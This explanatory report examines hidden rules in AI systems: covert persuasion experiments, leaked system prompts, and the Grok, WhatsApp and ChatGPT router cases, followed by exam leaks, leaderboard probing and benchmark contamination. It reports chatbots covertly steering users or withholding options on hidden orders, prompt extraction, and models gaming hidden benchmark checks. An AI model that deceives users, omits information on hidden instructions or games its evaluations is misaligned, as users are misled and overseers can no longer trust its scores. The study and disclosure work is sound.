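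People may notice more manipulation than they flag. Simple warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%, but people did not flag more. In a shopping experiment that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, fewer than one in four participants noticed that an assistant was steering them towards sponsored products.

In the largest test, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 registered voters for eight weeks of everyday use (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It had to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally.

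The study measured detection only indirectly. At the end, participants rated on a five-point scale their agreement that the platform had tried to persuade them and that it had felt biased. Ratings in the hidden-instruction group were 0.131 points higher for attempted persuasion and 0.122 points higher for bias than in the group without the instruction. Only 60% of the hidden-instruction group had ever had a conversation in which UBI came up. If the whole difference came from those people, their ratings rose by about 0.2 points. A single openly persuasive conversation raised ratings for attempted persuasion by 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.128 for the hidden instruction.

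Some users therefore sensed that something was off, and the group was also slightly less willing to recommend the platform or keep using it. But the survey's rating questions didn't cover what the chatbot was trying to persuade people of, so the ratings can't show whether anyone identified UBI. The consent form also mentioned that participants might see persuasive material, a hint that ordinary users don't get.

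### Constant rules and narrow ones

Rules about tone or topic should show up quickly in ordinary answers, while narrow rules should stay hidden because their conditions are rarely met. *AuditBench* broadly supports this for an investigator who is looking for hidden behavior.

It holds less well for ordinary users. Participants in the *AI Watchdog* study flagged only 4% of the flattering moves, although flattery was among the easiest behaviours for the *AuditBench* agent to find. Someone who has used only one version of a chatbot can notice that it flatters them without suspecting that anyone told it to. Neumann and colleagues warn that users may attribute behaviour to the model itself when it comes from a system prompt. They add that researchers have paid little attention to how prompts affect people who don't know about them.

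For narrow rules, Velez and colleagues' data suggest that the arithmetic is too optimistic about discovery. Their chatbot brought up UBI in about 3.4% of conversations, and people in that group had about 65 conversations each. If every conversation had carried the same 3.4% chance, the share of people who never encountered the subject would have been

0.966⁶⁵ ≈ 0.11, or 11%.

The real share was 40%, even though the researchers had added an economics story and suggested questions partway through to create more openings. How often users encounter a trigger depends on what they discuss. People who often discuss jobs and money will encounter this one repeatedly, while someone who mostly asks for recipes may never see it.

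These experiments hid roles, aims, biases and ways of speaking, which affect what a model writes but don't usually give a user a clear yes or no. None of them measured how many customers found a hidden acceptance threshold. A refund limit does give a clear yes or no, and money depends on it, so customers may well be more attentive than Velez and colleagues' participants were.

The experiments with ordinary users also didn't test what happens when people compare the answers they get. In Velez and colleagues' study, a hidden instruction made the chatbot argue against UBI with 903 people and for it with 519. If two of them had asked about losing jobs to automation and shown each other the replies, they might have seen the same chatbot take opposite sides.

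## Hidden instructions found in deployed products

Volunteers run public collections of hidden system prompts that users have extracted from chatbots, coding assistants and other products. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) merged four of these collections and studied the resulting 407 prompts from 62 companies.

Anthropic had published 31 of the prompts itself. The other 376 came from leaks or reconstructions that the researchers couldn't verify. Some prompts appeared in more than one collection, so the researchers compared the five-word sequences in each company's files. They counted two files as copies if they shared at least 85% of their combined sequences, unless the file names indicated different models. This left about 370 distinct documents.

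### What the prompts contain

A simple program split every prompt into paragraph-sized blocks and sorted each block into one category by its vocabulary. About 58% of the words were in blocks about using tools, for example to search the web or edit a file. Formatting and style made up 12%, memory and context 7%, safety policy 5% and legal matters 2%.

The program misclassifies many blocks. Patsakis and colleagues checked 48, six from each category, and found 35 (73%) in the right one. For tools and safety, four of six were right in each. The check itself relied on automated scoring. The ranking still seems fairly reliable. Even if a third of the words classed as tools were really about safety, tools would still lead by about 39% to 25%. But six blocks are too few to establish a category's error rate.

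Emphatic lines show the same pattern. Of 4,725 lines with words such as NEVER or REQUIRED, 639 were about tools and only 56 were about harmful content. Another 76 were about the model protecting itself or keeping its instructions secret.

Patsakis and colleagues conclude that a leaked prompt is more like a configuration file than a statement of values. However, a configuration can include a hidden acceptance criterion. If the shop told its chatbot to use the refund tool only for amounts up to $200, the program would probably count that sentence as tool text. The percentages also measure only how much companies wrote about a subject. The rule that decides a customer's case may be one sentence, and the researchers acknowledge that one sentence can be decisive.

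Even someone with the full text of a prompt may not be able to predict what the model will do. The prompts in 286 of the files include instructions to be both brief and thorough, and 85 files include instructions both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them. These instructions may apply to different situations, but where they overlap, a reader would have to test the model to find out what it does.

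The prompts seem to contain few passwords, if any. An off-the-shelf program flagged possible secrets in four files, but the researchers found only instructions about handling credentials there. The prompts also describe tools and their safeguards, which can help someone plan an attack.

Competitors could copy wording, and some prompts do share a lot of it. Half of the five-word sequences in a Tencent coding assistant's prompt also appear in the prompt of another assistant, Cline. But RooCode, an open-source offshoot of Cline, contains much of the same wording, so anyone could have copied it without a leak.

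### Published and leaked versions of the same prompt

For five Claude models, the collections contain both a prompt that Anthropic published and a leaked one.

| Model | Words in published prompt | Words in leaked prompt | Published text found word for word in the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
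| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |
| Average | 3,080 | 20,215 | 76% |

On average, the leaked prompts also devote a smaller share of their text to safety policy than the published ones (8.9% compared with 34.5%) and a larger share to tools (57.2% compared with 17.1%). Multiplying these shares by the average prompt lengths gives roughly 1,060 words of safety policy in a published prompt and 1,800 in a leaked one. The leaked prompts therefore seem to contain more safety rules, as well as about 11,000 more words on tools.

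For four of the models, most of the published text also appears in the leaked text. This suggests that Anthropic published real parts of its prompts and that the leaks are largely genuine. The low overlap for Sonnet 4.6 could mean that the two texts date from different times or that the leak is faulty.

When only part of a prompt is published, users can be fairly confident that the model receives the conditions they see, but a condition they don't see could still be somewhere in the other 17,000 words. Suppose the shop published its instructions on tone and honesty but left out those for the refund tool. Customers would learn how the chatbot talks but not that it has a $200 limit. They might also trust the shop more than they should, because they would think they had read all its rules.

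Companies may have innocent reasons for leaving tool instructions out. For example, the text might vary with the features each customer has turned on, so there would be no single version to publish.

### Grok and the sources it had to ignore

In February 2025, an X user asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on the platform and told it to print all the instructions it followed to answer. According to eWeek, the reply listed several rules that weren't in the question, including one to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Musk owns xAI, which makes Grok.

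An extracted instruction can be invented, but xAI confirmed this one. Its cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Babuschkin said Musk wasn't involved and xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. He also said xAI deliberately doesn't protect its prompts, because users should be able to see what it asks of Grok (Latin Times, 2025).

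Probing alone could have raised suspicion if users had asked the same question about many public figures and noticed that Grok never named these two. But the instruction removed sources from a search, so the results would have looked much like those of an ordinary search that hadn't found those sources. Asking Grok for its instructions produced the exact wording, which made the rule hard for xAI to deny and easy to remove.

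The disclosure gave attackers nothing useful, since no payment, account or safety check depended on the instruction. The public learned that a chatbot Musk promoted as "maximally truth-seeking" had been leaving out criticism of its owner. Babuschkin argued that the episode showed the system was working. xAI did soon remove the instruction, but only because someone happened to ask about it.

### Grok and the topic it kept raising

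For several hours in May 2025, Grok brought up the unfounded claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes one case in which a baseball podcast had asked about a player's statistics. Users could see from these replies that something had changed, without asking Grok for its instructions.

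xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had got around the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised stricter checks on changes, a team to monitor Grok around the clock, and publication of its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

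Here, ordinary use was enough to reveal that a rule existed, because its condition was so broad that even a question about baseball met it. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Grok had often contradicted Musk's views on immigration and transgender issues. Regular users could therefore tell that its sudden fixation was new.

Users couldn't tell from the outputs who had written the rule or whether xAI had approved it. The public had only the company's word on this, and xAI didn't release the added text or name the person responsible. When users asked Grok, it produced a supposed instruction to treat the claim as real and raise it even in reply to unrelated questions. The instruction matches Grok's behavior, but Grok could have made it up. Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll that month, and the technology news site The Decoder (2025) reported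 that xAI hadn't clarified whether the same change had caused this.

Publishing the prompts made later changes easier to notice. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in July 2025 users criticised a new instruction for Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. They could argue about the instruction without first inferring it from Grok's answers. But the published text lacked the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts that month.

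### WhatsApp's hidden notes

In October 2026, Redact, a company that sells tools for deleting social media content, found instructions for a WhatsApp support chatbot without talking to it. The company had noticed that WhatsApp's help pages contained text that browsers didn't display. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, by Redact's founder (Saltman, 2026), describes how the company then read and saved all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 hidden blocks of text on 80 of them.

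Rijo (2026) reports in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* that the hidden text was near an element called "HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude" in the help pages' source. Anyone who opened the source code could read it. Most of the blocks were routine, such as those explaining that refunds for the paid service WhatsApp Plus go through the app store.

One of the two notes that Redact singled out was on the page about deleting an account. People can do this only in the app, on their main phone and with a working number. For anyone who had lost the phone or number, the visible text explained that WhatsApp generally deletes inactive accounts after 120 days, or 365 days in the United States. The hidden text told the chatbot to repeat this and added three prohibitions:

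- It must not recommend contacting a data protection authority or any other regulator.
- It must not suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account manually.
- It must not recommend using a different phone with an active number.

The other note, on a page about reporting and blocking, applied when a user mentioned lawyers, courts or legal action. It barred the chatbot from citing WhatsApp's terms or privacy policy and from discussing WhatsApp's liability. The chatbot also had to avoid discussing privacy laws such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, even if the user raised them. WhatsApp's own European privacy policy states that people can complain to a regulator.

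WhatsApp confirmed to the magazine WIRED that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot and said a bug had made them visible. Its spokesperson said the company wanted its chatbots to give advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice." The hidden text disappeared from all 80 pages between October 15 and 18. *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that this happened after WIRED asked about it. WIRED's journalists also found the notes in archived copies from October 9, according to InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026). The wording is therefore much better documented than that of most leaked prompts.

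WhatsApp's explanation covers only part of the text. A support chatbot could easily mislead customers by assessing their lawsuits, but Cornelißen argues that telling people which regulator is responsible isn't legal advice. The explanation fits the deletion note especially badly, because that note applied to people who had lost a phone and might not have mentioned the law.

A user might have discovered the note about legal action by asking about the GDPR several times, with and without mentioning a lawyer, and comparing the replies. The deletion note would have been much harder to find, because it made the chatbot leave something out. A locked-out user would have heard about the waiting period, with no sign that the chatbot was withholding another option. Someone who already knew about the regulator could have tested for the omission, but would not have needed the chatbot's advice.

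The page code doesn't show whether the chatbot obeyed the notes. Redact didn't test this, according to Cornelißen, so its findings don't show how many users missed information because of them. WhatsApp's servers also sent the hidden text to Google's and Bing's web crawlers, but that doesn't show that either company's AI followed the instructions. Redact found no similar notes on 300 help pages for Facebook and Instagram, which Meta also owns.

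The public gained more from this disclosure than attackers did. Locked-out users could learn that WhatsApp had told the chatbot not to mention some options, and regulators could see what it had told the chatbot to leave out. The two notes contained no password or fraud check. InternetUA relays a warning from security specialists that people can use hidden prompts on web pages to manipulate an AI's answers. But an attacker here would have to change the text the chatbot received, and reading WhatsApp's pages doesn't let anyone edit them.

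### ChatGPT's switch to another model

The hidden rule in ChatGPT determined which model answered. In September 2025, users noticed that a different model sometimes replaced the one they had selected.

OpenAI had announced part of this in advance. On September 2, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) said that the company would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress," to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. The announcement did not specify exactly when this rule would apply.

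On September 27, a user posted evidence on X that ChatGPT was redirecting messages. The next day, a user called Lex published *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025), which covered 48 interactions. Lex examined the technical data attached to ChatGPT's replies, which includes the name of the model that wrote each one. Some replies came from "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model OpenAI hadn't documented. Other fields indicated that an automatic switcher had chosen it.

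Lex then looked at which messages had set off the switch. The user in these conversations called ChatGPT "Nexus." A plain request to "Distil that last reply for me" went to the normal model, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. Lex concluded that affection and talk about the chatbot's persona could set off the switch, not just acute distress.

The technical data is strong evidence that ChatGPT switched models, but the comparison is weaker evidence of why it did. The second message added both praise and a name, so we can't tell which mattered, and the earlier conversation may also have affected the switch. A better test would have varied one feature at a time in fresh conversations and repeated each message. Lex also used an AI model to parse the data and called the evidence "irrefutable," which is too strong a claim for 48 interactions from one user's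 tests.

OpenAI soon confirmed the main finding. In a September 28 statement reproduced in Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI was testing a new safety routing system. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics," the system might switch to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics. The system chose a model separately for each message, and the switch was temporary.

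Turley's description was broader than the example OpenAI had given four weeks earlier, but it didn't confirm Lex's account of the exact triggers. heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it remained unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger the switch. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that paying subscribers complained they couldn't turn the system off. In October, OpenAI (2025) described another arrangement, which sent sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without reasoning.

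Comparing the style of replies would not have been enough to establish the switch. In the OpenAI forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, Diana (2025) rated the model's fiction 14 out of 14 before early October and 4 afterwards. A change of model could explain such a drop, but so could a new system prompt, an update to the same model, or chance.

Asking ChatGPT which model was active was also unreliable. Turley said that it would tell users, but an OpenAI help article quoted in the same forum thread warns that a model's statements about itself can be wrong. It tells users to rely on a "Used GPT-5" label attached to the reply. The switch was also easy to miss for people who didn't know where to look. One user in the thread complained that the mobile app gave no sign of it, and that on a computer people had to hover over a tiny icon to see it.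 The Decoder had already reported in August that users could see the model by hovering over the "Regenerate" button.

Probing becomes much more effective once users can see which model replied, because each message then shows whether the switch occurred, much as each refund request gets a clear yes or no. Users still can't find a simple threshold, because the system judges free text and "sensitive" could depend on any part of a conversation. They can learn roughly what triggers the switch without recovering the whole rule.

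The label also doesn't give the reason for a switch. In a 2026 forum post, *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a user who had selected GPT-5.5 reported that an exported data file showed GPT-5.4 had answered every message. OpenAI's support staff had escalated the complaint but had not yet explained the switch. The file showed the mismatch, but not whether it was caused by a fault, an experiment or a decision to save money.

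This disclosure could help both the public and people trying to avoid a safeguard. Subscribers learned that they weren't always getting the model they had selected. Lex's examples also suggest that users can stay on the normal model by leaving out affection and references to a persona. Someone who does this might be an adult who finds the safety model patronising, or a person in the kind of distress OpenAI designed it for. But the examples concern harmless requests, so they don't show that rewording a message about real distress would get it past the system.

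### Why the known cases may not be typical

These collections mostly cover products that interest the people who collect prompts. Anthropic and OpenAI account for 210 of the 407 files, and coding assistants for 108. Someone who can extract a prompt is likely to try it on a famous chatbot before a landlord's screening tool or an insurer's claims assistant. Customers also can't question a system that sorts applications in the background and doesn't chat.

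Because most of the files are leaks, the collection can't show how often secrecy works. In a sample covering all 62 companies, Patsakis and colleagues found that 35 companies had prompts with at least one defence against extraction or planted instructions. Most of these relied only on telling the model not to disclose its instructions. If the prompts are genuine leaks, that instruction failed in these cases, but prompts that stayed secret would be missing from the sample. The controlled experiments described earlier are better evidence on success rates because the researchers also recorded failed attacks.

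The leaked text may also contain errors. Of the 407 files, 341 had no close copy in another collection that could help confirm them. The comparison with Anthropic's published prompts checks only the part that Anthropic published, not the thousands of extra words in the leaked text.

Differences between successive leaks are particularly unreliable evidence of how a prompt changed. In one series of leaked Claude prompts, about 15,000 words were new or missing from each version to the next, compared with 1,300 to 1,400 in Anthropic's official series. Patsakis and colleagues treat the leaked figure as a sign that the leaks are unstable rather than as a record of Anthropic's changes. Some of the difference could still be real, because the official prompts omit much of the tool text, and tool text made up most of the new words in the largest leaked change.

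Nobody knows how many hidden rules that matter to users remain undiscovered, because the number found depends on both how many exist and how likely outsiders are to find each one. Three discoveries would be expected from 6 rules with a 50% chance of discovery each, but also from 300 rules with a 1% chance each. The chance probably differs a great deal between rules. Grok's political instruction affected replies about baseball, while WhatsApp's deletion note applied only to people who had lost access to their phone or number, and was discovered because of a bug.

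Collecting more leaks wouldn't reveal q, because the undiscovered rules would still be missing from the count. An auditor with access to a company's complete prompts could estimate q for that company by listing all the rules and checking how many of them outsiders had already found.

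## What exam and benchmark leaks show about secret test items

Test items are the strongest case for secrecy because, unlike a refund limit, they stop working once candidates know them. An examiner who asks about 20 words wants to estimate how many thousand words a candidate knows, and can't do that if the candidate looked up those 20 the night before. Yet large testing companies have repeatedly failed to keep their items secret.

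### Kaplan and the computerised GRE

Many American graduate schools use the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) in admissions. In November 1993 the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs it, introduced a computerized adaptive version. An adaptive test chooses each question based on the candidate's earlier answers, so it needs only about half as many questions as a paper test. Candidates could take the adaptive version on almost any day, while ETS offered the paper GRE four times a year, with new questions each time.

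A year before the launch, two ETS test developers warned that candidates might pass questions to friends or a coaching school, and that groups might combine what they remembered. FairTest, which campaigns for testing reform, quotes the warning from court documents in *ETS and Test Cheating*. In May 1994, ETS assured a New York State Senate committee that it was using many pools of questions at once. In fact, it used a single pool until September 1994 and then replaced it with a second.

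Motz (1997), the judge in the later lawsuit, describes what happened next in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*. In August 1994 Jose Ferreira, who ran GRE courses at the test-preparation company Kaplan, took the test and sent three employees to take it too. Three more took it in October and November, and the questions they remembered overlapped heavily. Kaplan then sent another 15 people to take it in different parts of the country. Ferreira used the reports to compile a list of about 200 questions then in use, which Kaplan sent to ETS on December 10.

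ETS's president, Nancy Cole, allegedly replied that the questions were old. Kaplan sent two more employees, who saw the same questions. ETS suspended the computer test for the last week of December and offered it on fewer days until the following August. It also began rotating its question pools and sped up work on new ones.

Accounts differ on how many people took part. *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) gives 20, while the court gives 22, made up of groups of 4, 3 and 15. The court's figure doesn't seem to include the two people Kaplan sent in December. The first four saw the old pool, so only 18 people can have contributed to the list of 200.

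The figures for questions also measure different things. Kaplan told ETS that it had collected 70% to 80% of the questions on the test. If these were the 200 questions on the list, the pool held between 250 and 290. FairTest describes the list as "portions of 200 questions", so some were probably incomplete. In The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995), a Kaplan spokeswoman says that someone taking the test twice in six months would already know 50% of the questions.

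Kaplan told reporters that any student could have done the same. Motz thought this might understate how organised the effort was, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Kaplan Settles Dispute Over Computer Exams* calls the employees expert test-takers. But Cole conceded in a deposition that even one or two good memorisers could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage.

ETS sued within weeks. Motz dismissed its claims of fraud, breach of contract and unauthorised computer access, but left the copyright claim for trial. He wrote that no reasonable person would have blamed Kaplan if it had simply told ETS about the flaw. A court still had to decide whether Kaplan had used the copied questions unfairly, by running a publicity campaign to discredit a test for which it was not yet ready to coach students. *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero,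 1998) reports that Kaplan settled in January 1998 by paying $150,000 and promising not to memorise and reproduce ETS questions again. Kaplan did not admit to breaking the law.

ETS had a good reason to keep the questions secret, but not to keep the number of pools secret. If the legislators had known there was only one pool, they could have seen the problem months before Kaplan did.

### Shared questions in Asia and on Scoretop

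In 2002 ETS found Chinese- and Korean-language websites offering live GRE questions. By then the test ran six days a week and still reused questions. Candidates memorised questions and posted them online after the exam, according to The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002).

ETS compared score changes in 40 countries and found a significant rise only in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea, according to CBS News' *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters*. The South China Morning Post reported that average verbal scores rose by up to 100 points. ETS's *Paper-Based GRE General Test Returning to Parts of Asia* (2002) announced that the paper test would replace the computer test in these places from October, with one sitting in November and one in March.

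ETS couldn't tell from a rise in the average score who had cheated, so it restricted everyone. In the South China Morning Post's *Students angry at US test changes*, Chinese students objected that ETS had branded them cheats, and one said that most people studied on their own. The leak also harmed these students by giving universities reason to doubt every high score from the region. ETS also spent four years and $12 million on a redesigned GRE that it then abandoned, according to The Harvard Crimson.

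The GMAT, an admission test for business schools, had a similar leak. For five years the website Scoretop sold "VIP access" for $30 a month, which included questions still in use, according to FairTest's *GMAT Cheating Scandal Illustrates Computerized Testing Vulnerability* (2008). The test's owner, the Graduate Management Admission Council (GMAC), won $2.3 million in damages and shut the site. GMAC investigated 6,000 scores and cancelled 84, Fox News' *GMAT scores of MBA hopefuls tossed after cheating web site shut down* reports. According to GMAC's *Graduate Management Admission Council Completes Investigation of GMAT Test Takers* (2008), 12 of the people whose scores were cancelled had posted questions still in use, and the other 72 had written on Scoretop that they saw its questions in their exam. All 84 had left written evidence, and others may have benefited without mentioning it.

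In *GMAT Cheating*, Rudner, GMAC's chief psychometrician, argues that most Scoretop subscribers gained little or nothing, because few of the site's questions were live and the GMAT's question bank was so large that a candidate was unlikely to see one of them. GMAC had an interest in discouraging cheating, but the argument is sound, because the usefulness of a leaked list depends on how likely its questions are to appear on the buyer's test.

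### Why adaptive tests repeat their questions

That chance depends on how the test selects questions. A question that is far too easy or too hard for a candidate reveals little about their ability. In a common statistical model, the information a question provides is

I = a²P(1 − P),

where P is the candidate's chance of answering correctly and a measures how sharply the question separates stronger candidates from weaker ones. Information is greatest when P is 50%, and doubling a quadruples it. An adaptive test keeps picking the most informative question for its current estimate of the candidate's ability, so it returns again and again to the few questions with a high a. Specialists call these "thoroughbreds", according to Kelly (1999), in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Procedures for Enhancing Test Security*.

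Besides a question's exposure rate, the share of tests on which it appears, test designers track test overlap, the share of questions that two tests have in common, averaged over all pairs of tests. Chen, Ankenmann and Spray (2003), in *The Relationship Between Item Exposure and Test Overlap in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, show how the two are connected. For a large number of tests of the same length, the overlap is approximately

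T = (n/k)S² + k/n,

where n is the number of questions in the pool, k is the number on each test, and S² is the variance of the exposure rates.

If question i has an exposure rate of rᵢ, two random candidates both get it with a probability of about rᵢ². The sum of these squares is the expected number of shared questions, and dividing it by k gives the overlap. The variance in exposure rates matters because squaring gives heavily used questions much more weight.

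Suppose a pool has 360 questions and each test has 20. If the computer chose questions at random, all the exposure rates would be equal, S² would be zero and the overlap would be 20/360, or 5.6%. In a simulation described in an earlier version of the work, *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate* (Chen, Ankenmann and Spray, 1999), an adaptive test with no limits on exposure had a variance of 0.01376. The overlap was therefore

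18 × 0.01376 + 0.056 ≈ 0.30.

Two candidates would share six of their 20 questions on average. At least one question appeared on every test, and 61% of the pool never appeared. A coaching company would need to collect only about 140 questions to have every question in use.

Writing more questions barely reduces the overlap if the selection rule stays the same. In another simulation that Chen and colleagues cite, with 30 questions per test, doubling the pool from 360 to 720 questions lowered the overlap only from 37% to 34%.

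### Limiting exposure

The standard remedy is a method that Sympson and Hetter introduced in 1985. In outline, it works like this:

1. The testing company sets a maximum exposure rate, such as 20%.
2. It gives each question a control number between 0 and 1.
3. When the test selects a question, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the draw is below the control number, the candidate gets the question. Otherwise the computer tries another one.
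4. The company simulates thousands of tests, adjusts the control numbers, and repeats this until no question exceeds the maximum.

If the test selects a question for half of all candidates, a control number of 0.4 reduces its exposure rate to 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. The company has to repeat the simulations because skipping one question means others appear more often.

In the simulation with 360 questions, combining this method with rules to balance the topics reduced the overlap to 9.7% and the unused share of the pool to 22%.

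The drawback is that candidates often get a less informative question. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. If the substitutes reduce the total by 20%, the standard error rises by about 12%, and the test would need 25% more questions to make up for it. The loss depends on how much less informative the next-best questions are.

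The maximum also applies only to candidates as a whole. In a simulation that Kelly cites, a very hard question had an exposure rate of 20% overall but close to 100% among the most able candidates. If those candidates talk mainly to one another, the maximum hardly protects the question. Later methods therefore set a separate maximum for each level of ability.

Exposure control makes casual sharing less useful, but it can't stop an organised group. Even if the 360-question test chose its questions at random, 18 people with perfect memories would together see

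1 − (1 − 20/360)¹⁸ ≈ 64%

of the pool. Anyone who studied their list would then recognise about 64% of the questions on their own test. Using ten such pools at once would cut this to about 10%, but the company would have to write 3,600 questions. Cost was one of the early objections to adaptive tests. Education Week's *The Test No One Needs* (1995) argued that they needed "thousands upon thousands" of questions, compared with fewer than 500 a year for new paper tests.

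### Leaderboards that reveal their answers

In AI evaluation, the test-takers are models and the developers who train them. A benchmark is a set of problems for comparing models. Developers can learn its hidden answers even if nobody leaks them, because every score gives some information about the answers.

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, gives entrants the test questions and keeps the answers secret. Entrants submit answers and see a score on a public leaderboard, which covers only part of the test. The rest decides the final ranking. If the public part has 4,000 yes/no questions and the scores are exact, changing one answer moves the score up or down by 1/4,000, so an entrant can recover every answer in that part with about one submission per question.

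Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a faster attack. The attacker submits k random lists of answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote on each question. Each kept list is slightly better than chance on the public questions, and the vote combines these small advantages. Blum and Hardt prove that the result can beat 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n), where n is the number of public questions. For 4,000 questions, a rough calculation gives a public score of about 61% after 1,000 submissions, even though the attacker never read a question. The same list would still score about 50% on the private questions.

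Their remedy, called the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, an entrant can see at most about 100 improvements, however many lists they submit. Most random lists then reveal almost nothing. With a suitable margin, the error in the best score shown is at most of the order of

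(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

The number of submissions now enters only through its logarithm, so going from 1,000 submissions to a million makes little difference.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 public answers. Kaggle's scores soon became far too high, while the Ladder's stayed close to the true scores. Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 genuine submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, which suggests that honest entrants lose little under the Ladder. However, these entrants had hardly overfitted to the public answers, so the results don't show whether the Ladder helps against real probing.

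The guarantee assumes one account per entrant. The 2015 paper *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* finds that when entrants use more than one, the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

Small, heavily used test sets are the most exposed. By 2024 the ARC Prize, a contest built on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). The organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

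Secrecy about procedure can distort a ranking too. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, had an undisclosed policy that let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a simulation in which testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Keeping the policy secret didn't protect any test questions, and it prevented readers from accounting for the advantage.

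A developer can probe a score without being dishonest. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three leading models repeatedly rewrite programs for graphics processors, keeping each version that scored better in a few measured settings. Of the 53 programs that ended up clearly faster there, 16 (30%) either brought no clear gain in a hidden setting or gave wrong answers. One ran 8.1 times as fast as the original in the measured settings but 10% slower in the hidden one. Two of the 16 failures were harmless because the hardware left no room for improvement.

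The instructions for three of the tasks had accidentally disclosed the hidden setting, so Gallego reran them with and without the disclosure. With it, models wrote special code for the hidden setting in four cases. Removing the disclosure eliminated this kind of gaming, but the share of programs that passed the hidden check stayed about the same.

In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed to be motivated largely by finding out how they were scored, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

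### Test questions in the training data

Test questions can also end up in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects, and hidden tests check the models' fixes. The projects are public, including the original fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

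OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't measure how much memorization raised their scores, because GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to elicit them.

Engineers also reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because an older OpenAI model often failed them, and found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 problems. Many of the hidden tests required something that was not in the task description. One required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed. A model that had memorised the original fix could use the right name, so the flawed tests rewarded memorisation.

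OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in which it had found less contamination. The best models' pass rate on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, again partly because hidden tests enforce unstated requirements.

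A newer study, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), tested four base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test with their answers, and in one case copied a typing error. It reproduced 96% of the programming test HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

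When the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. This is a harsh correction, because ERNIE might have solved some of those questions without the leak.

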